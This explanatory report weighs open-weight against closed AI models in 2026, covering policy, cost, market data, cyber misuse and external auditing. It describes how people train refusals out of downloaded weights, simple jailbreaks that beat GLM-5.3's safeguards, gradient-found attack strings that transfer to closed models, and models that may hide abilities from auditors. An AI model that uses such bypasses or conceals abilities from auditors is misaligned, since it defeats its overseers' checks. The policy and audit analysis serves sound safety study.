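Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money. The signatories' financial interests are a reason to check the letter's claim that open weights also increase competition in chips and cloud services, where several signatories are strongest, but those interests don't refute the letter.

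After the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration temporarily dropped the harsher measures and turned to making American models more competitive. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that officials were defending open-weight models in general while accusing Chinese companies of stealing American technology. In August the administration had a framework for cooperating with developers before they released certain models, but it did not cover restrictions on Chinese models, which were still being negotiated separately, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

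Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower approach that includes limits on government purchases. China could also restrict the supply. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export controls on AI technology, including open-weight models. Either government could make new weights harder to get, but could not recall those that people have already downloaded.

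### How far open models trail closed ones

Weights give people little independence if the only models they can download are much worse than the closed ones. Mozilla's September 2026 report gives two estimates of the gap, based on the research group Epoch AI's single index of model capability. Open models trailed closed ones by eight points on average, or about four months, and by five points on 1 September 2026.

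Mozilla made the other estimate from data collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI models on tasks of different lengths. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to the results for open and closed models, and calculated that open models lag 4.4 months behind closed ones.

How much less an open model can do depends on both its lag in months and how fast closed models are improving. If the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every *D* months, a lag of *L* months means they can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as open models can. Mozilla found a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time fell to four months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.1 times as long.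 In Mozilla's data, however, open models were improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. Mozilla calls its method a simplified reproduction, and the closed model it highlights, Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer among Anthropic's strongest.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Kimi K3 ranked first in a website-coding test in which developers voted without knowing which model had written the code. In professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Open models were much weaker at finding several facts in a very long text. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% on one such test, against 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mozilla notes that companies ran most of these comparisons themselves.

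Kimi K3's price advantage was smaller in use than on its price list. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 30% of Anthropic's prices for Fable 5. But K3 produced about 130 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' tests, roughly twice the median for other models. Taboga reports that running all the tests cost $2,437 with K3 and $5,631 with Fable 5, so K3 cost 43% as much. K3 also generated text at less than half the speed.

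These results count against Widder, Whittaker and West on power over models. The three argued that only a few companies had the means to train a large model from scratch. Since then, several more developers have released models only months behind the best closed ones, and at least one may have done so cheaply. DeepSeek said the computing for the base model behind R1 cost $5.6 million, while outside estimates were $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, and analysts have questioned it.

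The new developers are mostly Chinese companies, some with state support, so power over models has spread to more companies and another country but not to the public. These developers may also depend on the closed models they compete with. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3. If distillation, or training on another model's outputs, explains most of the progress, closed developers could slow their rivals by making closed models harder to copy.

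Taboga gives a technical reason to doubt that copying explains everything. A model that imitates another learns from situations the original got into, so it has no examples to follow once it makes a mistake the original would not have made. If it has a chance *ε* of departing from the original at each step, the chance of at least one departure in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*. With a 1% chance per step, that is 63% over 100 steps. A company that wants its model to complete long tasks therefore has to train it to recover from its own mistakes, and training on a rival's answers is a poor way to do that.

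### What it takes to run a large model

A downloaded model still needs hardware. Suppose a company wants to run a model with one trillion parameters and stores each parameter in four bits (half a byte) to save memory.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 1 trillion × 0.5 bytes | 500 gigabytes |
| Memory on a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips | 8 × 80 gigabytes | 640 gigabytes |
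| Rent per hour | 8 × $1.80 | $14.40 |
| Rent per month | $14.40 × 730 hours | About $10,500 |

Seven chips would be just enough to hold the weights, but the model also needs memory for each conversation it is handling. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for any one token. This saves computing but not memory, because the next token may need different weights. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 would fill 1,400 gigabytes and need at least 18 such chips. Three full servers would cost about $31,500 a month.

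Kapoor and colleagues took the rental price from the cloud company Lambda in February 2024, and the A100 is an old chip, so a company renting today would pay a different amount. They used the same price to estimate that training the Llama 2 models cost about $6 million. Anyone who downloads a model avoids that kind of expense, a large saving even if running the model is not cheap.

Most small users would do better to pay another company to host the model. According to Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, open models cost an average of 23 cents per million tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter in mid-2025. At that price, $10,500 buys about 46 billion tokens. A server rented for $10,500 a month would have to process more than 17,000 tokens a second, day and night, to match that price. The comparison is rough because many of those models were much smaller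 than one trillion parameters.

The company could rent from Lambda or from a larger cloud provider. Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). Most of the AI chips they rent out come from Nvidia. A user with modest needs can sometimes avoid renting, since Meta says two powerful Apple desktops can run Muse Spark Open, but a business with thousands of customers needs servers.

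Open weights do give that business a choice of provider. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first such increase for an open model in Mozilla's data. Its customers could look for another company to host the same weights. If the maker of a closed model raises its prices, customers can pay more or switch to another model, which may mean rewriting their software.

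The evidence on chips and cloud services still supports Widder, Whittaker and West. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later, while the use of open models grew quickly. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of releasing K3 because it ran out of computing capacity. Kapoor and colleagues, citing Widder, Whittaker and West, conceded in 2024 that open models were unlikely to reduce concentration in computing and specialised hardware, though they expected them to increase competition in some parts of the industry.

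### Who keeps the customers

The best public evidence on which models people use comes from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) combined OpenRouter's records for summer 2025 with prices and test scores. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned more than 95% of the revenue, although they cost about six times as much as open ones and scored only around 10% better on important tests.

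Open models have since gained ground on OpenRouter. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models by tokens in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. On 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Taboga estimates that the closed models of the four leading American developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23% in one week of July.

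The four developers' weekly use on OpenRouter still grew in absolute terms, from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026, nearly forty times as much, while the total grew to 58 trillion. Share of tokens is also a poor measure of share of revenue. If closed models still cost six times as much per token as the rest, 23% of the tokens would bring in about 64% of the revenue. At the same price ratio, the 80% share in 2025 works out to 96% of revenue, close to what Nagle and Yue observed.

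OpenRouter is also a small and unusual sample. Nagle and Yue estimate that it carried just under 1% of the market for paid requests to language models. It attracts customers who want to switch easily between models, which probably makes open models look more popular than they are elsewhere. It leaves out subscriptions to ChatGPT and similar products, and large companies' direct contracts. It also leaves out people who run open models on their own computers, which makes open models look less popular, and nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

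Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that cost more and scored lower than some available open model. They calculated that replacing those closed models with open ones would have cut average prices by about 70% and saved customers roughly $25 billion across the whole market in 2025. The $25 billion total assumes the rest of the market behaves like OpenRouter. They point out that customers could have made some of the savings by moving to newer and cheaper closed models.

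Nagle and Yue suggest several reasons why customers stay with closed models. Test scores may miss qualities that matter at work, such as reliability. A company may have spent months fitting its instructions and software to one model, or may want a supplier it can sue. Some managers choose a famous brand to be safe, and some wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data to the public. Nagle and Yue's data cannot distinguish between these reasons. Nagle is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source software.

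*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price went with only about 0.5–0.7% more use. Price seems to matter little when customers choose between different models, but the expensive models are often better, so the study does not show how many customers would leave if a rival offered the same quality for less. Taboga mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

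A developer survey helps to explain why more companies have not followed. In May 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData questioned 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those who used open models had them in production, meaning in a finished product or service, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. Of all the developers surveyed, therefore, about 45% had closed models in production and 40% had open ones.

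The difference was greatest in large companies, where 73% of those using closed models had them in production, compared with 57% of those using open models. SlashData concludes that money and expertise are not the main obstacle, since large companies have plenty of both. Yet 27% of developers named infrastructure and computing costs as a difficulty with open models, more than named any other, while 17% complained about the models' performance. Both findings make sense if large companies can afford the servers but would rather pay someone else to run them.

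Investors also seemed to see an advantage in having customers and other products. In the two days after Kimi K3's release, shares in the Chinese AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, while Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses outside AI, fell by about 1%. Other news also affected markets, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so Taboga does not attribute the falls to the release alone.

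The evidence on customers is therefore mixed. Customers can now switch from a closed model to an open one that is nearly as good, and many on OpenRouter have. Widder, Whittaker and West did not expect this to matter much. But closed developers probably still receive most of the revenue, and companies that already have customers can sell them open models too.

Better figures could settle much of this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to publish how many tokens they process and how much they earn from them, and Amazon, Microsoft and other hosts would have to do the same for open models. With several years of such data, researchers could see whether revenue was shifting along with token use and who profited when a customer switched. They would also have to survey companies that run models on their own machines, because no central record of that use exists.

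There may be an earlier test of how much open developers depend on closed ones. In October 2026 Anthropic added safeguards that make its models harder to distil, according to Zhou. If such safeguards become common and open models then fall much further than four months behind, their developers probably relied heavily on copying. If the lag stays about the same, they can keep up largely through their own work.

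## The case for keeping frontier models and methods secret

Companies that withhold their models and methods usually cite both safety and competition. Ilya Sutskever told The Verge in March 2023 that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much. He said competition was the more pressing reason for withholding details of GPT-4, and that safety would matter more as models became more powerful. The two reasons do not justify the same secrets. Fear of misuse may justify withholding a model's weights, but it is hard to see how it could justify withholding what a company paid its data workers.

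### Misuse of released weights

A company that runs a closed model can respond when people misuse it. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) explains that Anthropic screens requests for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons and can close a customer's account. Anthropic can also repair a safeguard when someone gets around it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights.

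Developers train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can train the refusals away. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and found it potentially harder to trick with clever wording than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever wording.

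In a July 2026 Anthropic statement on open weights, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, names misuse as one of his two main worries. His example is biology, where attackers may have a large advantage. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years at best, even with an effort like the US government's covid vaccine programme.

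Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wants governments to require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks these tests should determine whether open weights add risk.

The companies that defended open weights in July 2026 warned in their letter, which Willison quotes, that closed models can also "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The developer of a closed model can still act on misuse it notices, so a difference between open and closed models remains. But the warning about failures that outsiders cannot detect is a good argument against secrecy about failures.

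### Access without the weights

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes a way to share a model's useful abilities without giving people the model. The developer lets people use the system under conditions that limit what they can do. It must also stop them from escaping those limits by altering the system or working out how it was built. Shevlane thinks this works best when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because users who never have a copy of the software can hardly modify it.

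A recent example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. The model could by itself build sophisticated exploits, which are programs or techniques that use flaws in software to break into it. In the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain that the company expected other models to gain this ability and wanted to give defenders a head start. It therefore offered the model only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

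The reporters Baptista and Chen note that only vetted organisations can use the later Mythos 5, which is Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. The safeguards on the public version are hard to design because much cybersecurity work is dual-use, meaning it can help or harm. For example, Anthropic wants defenders to be able to scan their own code for flaws, but attackers can run the same scan.

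Widder, Whittaker and West object that companies call a model too dangerous to release and then sell it by contract. Anthropic's Mythos fits that description. The danger could still be real, because a contract lets Anthropic choose its customers, watch what they do and cut them off. The objection is stronger against how Anthropic chooses customers, because it decides who counts as trustworthy and also earns money from those it accepts. A small security team that it turns away has nobody to appeal to unless someone outside the company reviews its decisions.

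In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that open release has done far more good than harm for most software and AI. For some highly capable models, however, they think the risks could be extreme enough that developers should withhold the weights, at least at first. They suggest three other ways to keep some of the benefits of openness: a developer can release a model gradually and watch for problems, give researchers and auditors structured access to examine it, or let the public take part in decisions about how to develop and govern it.

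Structured access replaces some of the outside scrutiny that open weights allow. Public participation is meant to replace some of the spread of control, which is harder to replace because a company can ask for the public's views and then ignore them. Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, said in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models was preventing a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America.

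### How much time secrecy buys

A restricted release protects people only until somebody else offers a similar model without restrictions. In June 2026, intelligence leaders from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep AI's cyber capabilities from malicious users.

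Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to KrASIA, the company first limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users, and delayed the public release by about two weeks for more security checks. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using the models most capable of building exploits.

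Anthropic's defenders therefore had a head start of just under five months. Baptista and Chen reported test results from Z.ai that suggest GLM-5.3 had caught up in one skill but not in another.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws in code and confirming that they are real | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
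| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

In six hours, GLM-5.3 finished about 53% as many attack-development tasks as Mythos 5, so Anthropic still had a real advantage in the skill it had most reason to restrict. The comparison does not include the Preview model that Anthropic first withheld in April.

Whether five months is long enough depends on how much defenders can fix in that time. They can fix a flaw in a web browser and send the update to millions of people, but hospitals and factories often run old software that nobody updates. Defenders found the 10,000 flaws in Glasswing's count, but users are safer only after someone fixes them.

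### The GLM-5.3 report and marginal risk

In Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3, published on 29 September 2026, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while they never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The report concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what attackers could do, though it accepted that defenders could use the model too.

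Kapoor and colleagues asked in 2024 how much danger an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older tools, which they called its marginal risk. The same question applies to the report. When they reviewed the research on misuse, they found too little evidence to measure marginal risk. Studies had also reached different conclusions, partly because they examined different parts of the problem and made different assumptions. The evidence on GLM-5.3 fits into their six-step framework as follows.

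1. *Specify the threat.* Fasano and colleagues have in mind attackers who use GLM-5.3 to build exploits. It matters who these attackers are. In a comparison of Mythos with the older GLM-5.2, mtslive's *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argues that the stronger model adds much more danger in an amateur's hands than in those of a hostile state, which might already employ hundreds of experts.
2. *Estimate the existing risk.* People could already download capable models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help to develop exploits, and in a later assessment CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench. If CAISI and Z.ai ran that test in similar ways, then 22 points of GLM-5.3's score were new.
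3. *Examine the existing defences.* Software companies already correct flaws and watch their networks for intruders, and some of them had months of help from Mythos Preview.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Irregular, a security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that each needed several stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
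5. *Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.* A company can correct each flaw once it knows about it, and can use GLM-5.3 itself to look for more. The difficulty is the number of flaws and the time users take to install corrections.
6. *State the assumptions and uncertainties.* The tests were simulations, and success in a simulation does not tell anyone how often real criminals will succeed. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to give weight to CAISI's and Irregular's tests.

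On this evidence, GLM-5.3 adds some risk, mainly to targets that less skilled attackers could not have broken into before. The safeguard figures measure how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.3 without retraining it. They are weaker evidence of added risk than they look, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 could also be downloaded, and CAISI had already warned that people who host such models can get round the safeguards. Most of the added risk therefore comes from the model's greater ability. Better safeguards might have put off an impatient amateur but would have delayed a determined attacker only briefly.

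Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, looked for signs of harm outside the laboratory and, more than a month after the release, saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He revisited this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) at the end of October, after a run of serious disclosures about widely used software that people were calling "Black October". He largely stood by it but admitted that he was nervous about it.

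He also described a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert accepts that this could have serious consequences, but points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site. October's disclosures are ambiguous too, because defenders use AI to find and report flaws. A sharp rise in reported flaws could come before a wave of attacks, or it could mean that companies are fixing the flaws in time.

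Comparing a model with its rivals on release day doesn't account for what happens to it later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that people can weaken a model's safety training after release, and that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model remains easy to trick. The framework proposes deciding in advance which conditions would trigger a new evaluation. It also recommends the most intensive testing for any open-weight model more capable than the best closed ones.

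The framework has a further weakness when developers release models often, because each release becomes part of the existing risk against which the next is assessed. GLM-5.3 adds only a little risk to Kimi K3, which added a little to GLM-5.2. A regulator that approved every small increase could therefore allow a large one that it would have refused if a single developer had proposed it all at once. An assessor can avoid this by also comparing each model with the risk that existed on a fixed date, such as the start of the year.

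### Racing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a different reason for secrecy in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). In a future race to build extremely powerful AI, he argued, publishing code and scientific results would help the developers who were behind to catch up, leaving the leader less time to spend on safety.

The leading developer can take a precaution and stay ahead only if the resulting delay is shorter than its lead. Suppose it is six months ahead and needs four months for extra safety work. It can do the work and still finish two months ahead. But if published research cuts its lead to three months, a rival that skips the safety work will finish a month before it. Precautions that make a system less capable can also put the leader behind if its lead is small.

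Bostrom thought greater openness would mostly do good in the short term, and that openness about safety methods and a developer's goals was probably good in the long term too. He worried about openness in source code, science and possibly information about a system's abilities. Using a mathematical model of a race to build AI, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in 2016 that teams took greater risks when they knew more about one another's progress. A team that learns it is slightly behind can see how much safety work it would have to skip to win.

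The argument depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. Anthropic did this to some extent with Mythos Preview, since it could have sold the model widely in April but chose to have defenders look for flaws first. But nothing in the argument obliges a company to do this, and outsiders cannot tell whether it does unless it discloses something about its safety work.

Secrecy can also increase danger when the developer is hostile. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, and he writes that it makes no difference whether that government releases the weights. In his view, the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to an army and a security service.

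### Theft and copying

An outsider who steals a closed model's weights gets nearly everything an open release would have provided, and the developer may not find out. A company that withholds weights because they are dangerous must therefore also guard them well. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Joshua Saxe, who used to lead technical work on AI security at Meta, compared the security culture inside frontier developers to a "grad student lab". If Saxe is right, the developers' secrecy may stop ordinary criminals but give much less protection against a foreign intelligence service.

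Distillation does not require stealing anything from the company's computers, and it takes far less computing than training from scratch. Amodei says this lets Chinese developers partly get around American limits on chip sales and come within a few months of the best American models. He doubts that copying alone can make their models better than the ones they copy.

The quality of the copies is disputed. The White House said in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 that distilled models do not match the original's full performance, although they can appear to on some tests. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

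Withholding weights does little to stop distillation, which requires only the model's answers. A developer can limit suspicious accounts or show customers less of what the model produces. When OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in 2024, it showed customers a summary of the model's reasoning and withheld the full text, partly for competitive advantage. Hiding the reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but also makes it harder for customers and researchers to see how the model reached a wrong answer.

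The risk of copying also applies to methods. The two graduates who rebuilt GPT-2 worked from OpenAI's description, and a rival with more money could do much more with a full account of a current model. A company that withholds weights for safety is consistent if it also withholds the parts of the method that would let others reproduce the same dangerous abilities.

### Paying for research

A frontier developer spends heavily before it has anything to sell, and some of that money goes on experiments that fail. A competitor who reads a full account of the successful experiments can avoid paying for the failures. Trade secret law protects a method only while the company keeps it secret, so publishing the method gives up that protection.

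Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, extended the argument to other companies' open models on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. "Open-weight models are inherently decelerationist," he wrote on X, meaning they slow AI down, because they "deter further AI capex" (spending on equipment such as data centres). As cloudmagazin (2026) explains, Ball thought open models did about as much for the adoption of AI as closed ones but slowed improvement in the best models, because investors would not pay for a new model that others would soon give away.

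A small change in how long a company stays ahead of open models can matter a great deal to an investor. In a hypothetical case, a company spends $2 billion on a model that earns $400 million a month, after running costs, until an equally good open model appears, and $50 million a month after that. If the open model appears after five months, the company has just recovered its $2 billion. If it appears after three months, the company has recovered $1.2 billion and needs another 16 months to earn the rest from a model that is going out of date.

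The commercial case supports closed weights but discourages restricted releases, so it works against the caution that the safety case recommends. In a June essay that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball wrote that AI companies make most of their profit in the few months when a new model is widely available, and that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window". He added that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve the hundred companies that a government chooses to let in. A company that follows this reasoning will withhold the weights but sell access to as many customers as it can, as soon as it can.

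Critics quickly attacked Ball's post. The AI Daily Brief reported that he had also guessed the Trump administration could discourage regulated companies from using Chinese models by having agencies create uncertainty about the rules. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026) reports that he withdrew that idea after the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the investor Martin Casado objected. His claim about investment is a separate argument.

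In response to such worries, the investor Tunguz argues that competition tends to speed up innovation. His examples are OpenAI, which had halved the cost of running its models, and Moonshot, which had introduced a new design for part of its own. Both are efficiency improvements, which a company has strong reason to make when its rivals charge less. They are weaker evidence that anyone will pay for the next very large training run.

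Market evidence on whether open weights deter investment is mixed. Z.ai gives its weights away, yet by late June its shares had risen more than 2,000% since their January listing, so investors were willing to back an open-weight developer. The shares fell sharply in the days after Kimi K3 appeared, as Taboga reported. That fall fits Ball's reasoning, although other news was also moving markets. Spending on AI chips kept growing through this period, so if open weights do deter investment, the effect had not yet outweighed the other reasons to invest.

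Ball's argument also fits badly with Bostrom's. If open weights slow the development of the best models, someone who fears a reckless race has a reason to welcome their release. Openness could narrow the gap between rivals while slowing all of them, but a company that uses both arguments for secrecy should say which effect it expects to be larger.

### Which secrets each reason covers

Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate over open models shallow. A useful test for each secret is whether there would still be a reason to keep it if the company earned nothing by it. The first three reasons in this table could pass that test, but the last could not.

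| Secret | Misuse | Racing | Theft and copying | Commercial return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, for models with dangerous abilities | Yes, rivals could build on them | Yes | Yes |
| Training methods | Partly, where they would help others rebuild a dangerous ability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data sources | Only for dangerous material, such as some biological data | Weakly | Partly, since a full list helps a copier | Yes |
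| Labour conditions | No | No | No | Weakly, by hiding costs and avoiding criticism |
| Energy use | No | Weakly, since it hints at the scale of training | No | Weakly, since it hints at costs |
| Test results | Only for details that would help an attacker | Partly, since scores reveal progress | No | Partly, since poor results cost sales |
| Incidents | Only until the company has fixed the fault | No | Only for details of a weakness that is still open | Yes, since bad news costs customers |

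Safety can justify withholding the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, and enough of the method to keep others from reproducing it, but it does not justify the same secrecy for a model without them. Even Amodei regards open weights for such models as a public good, so a company that keeps one closed is protecting its business. The company may be entitled to do that, but it should not describe the decision as a safety measure.

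Safety justifies much less secrecy about training data than companies practice. A developer might reasonably keep quiet about a collection of dangerous biological research, but that is no reason to hide whether it trained on newspapers, novels or its customers' messages. Competition and the fear of copyright lawsuits better explain that secrecy.

Developers have no safety reason to keep the pay and conditions of data workers secret. The case for hiding energy use is almost as weak. A precise energy figure for one training run would help a rival estimate how much computing the run used, but OpenAI published the chip-hours for its larger gpt-oss model. A whole company's yearly energy total would reveal much less than chip-hours do.

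Test results and incidents are different because a company has safety reasons to publish them. Anthropic and CAISI both published findings about GLM-5.3's ability to build attacks, so neither can think such findings are always too dangerous to share. A developer can remove the details that would help an attacker and still report how the model performed. It can delay reporting an incident until it has fixed the fault, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. After that, only the commercial reason for secrecy remains.

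The racing argument is the best safety reason for hiding test results, since rivals can use scores to judge how far ahead a company is. But developers already advertise their best scores when they launch a product, which gives rivals much of that information. And a company that withholds weights because a model is dangerous is asking the public to accept a claim about what the model can do, which nobody outside the company can check without test results.

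## What outsiders can test through a company's own service

Anyone who pays for a closed model can send it thousands of requests and study the answers, so outsiders need not rely only on the test results a company chooses to publish. People disagree about how much outsiders can learn this way. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave the example of testing inputs and outputs.

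Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call that claim unsubstantiated in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and argue that auditors need to see more than a model's answers. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models and would benefit from better access.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
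| Black-box | The model's answers to requests | That a fault exists, if some request brings it out |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | The same, with a better-guided search for faults |
| De facto white-box | The means to run any analysis on the model, but not to copy its weights | Nearly everything that white-box access allows |
| White-box | The weights and all the model's internal activity | Hidden abilities, faults that ordinary requests rarely trigger, and some of the reasons for an answer |
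| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Where a fault came from and how the developer dealt with it |

Outside-the-box access can accompany any of the others.

An auditor with only black-box access can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every possible request. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000, an auditor who sends 10,000 random requests has only about a 10% chance of seeing one.

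An auditor who has a model's weights can search much more efficiently for requests that produce forbidden answers, by calculating how each small change to a request would affect the chance of such an answer. These searches often find strings of text that look like nonsense and that a person would be unlikely to try. Casper and colleagues note that this method produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Researchers developed the attacks on an open model whose weights they had, then tried the same text on the two closed models.

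White-box access also helps an auditor find evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose the auditor worries that a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. Through an API, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model didn't do this. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can train a simple program to predict from it whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program can't, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers. This is stronger evidence than the conversations but not proof, because methods for reading a model's internal activity are still imperfect.

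A refusal is also hard to interpret from outside. The model may lack a dangerous ability or have learned not to show it, or a filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can check whether training it on a few examples brings the ability back.

### Changes behind the same name

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and its older, cheaper GPT-3.5. They asked every version whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

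Many readers took an early version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointing out that all 500 numbers tested in that version were prime. They added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always "composite". Testing only primes had made this change look like a severe loss of ability. They also criticised the programming test, which counted an answer as a failure if the model added helpful text around working code.

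The 84.0% figure comes from a revised version of the paper, in which half the numbers are composite. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on those questions, so the March model was doing more than guessing. The two results probably differ because the tests used different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor removed any with a factor below 30, so that the models could not use shortcuts. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, so many were even, and the March model could rule those out from the last digit.

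The revised data still support Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but nobody had shown a loss of ability. The average length of its answers fell from 638 characters to four because the June model ignored the instruction to work step by step. Without that instruction, the March model scored only 59.6% and the June model 51.0%. Zou himself told Scientific American that it was very hard to tell whether the models were getting better or worse overall. The distinction may not matter to customers, since either kind of change can break a program that relies on the old behaviour.

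OpenAI labelled those two versions by date, but finding changes that a company does not announce requires repeated testing. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to do this with APIs that return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) and recorded the probabilities for one token of output. The probabilities vary slightly even when the model has not changed, so they counted only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual variation. They estimate that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

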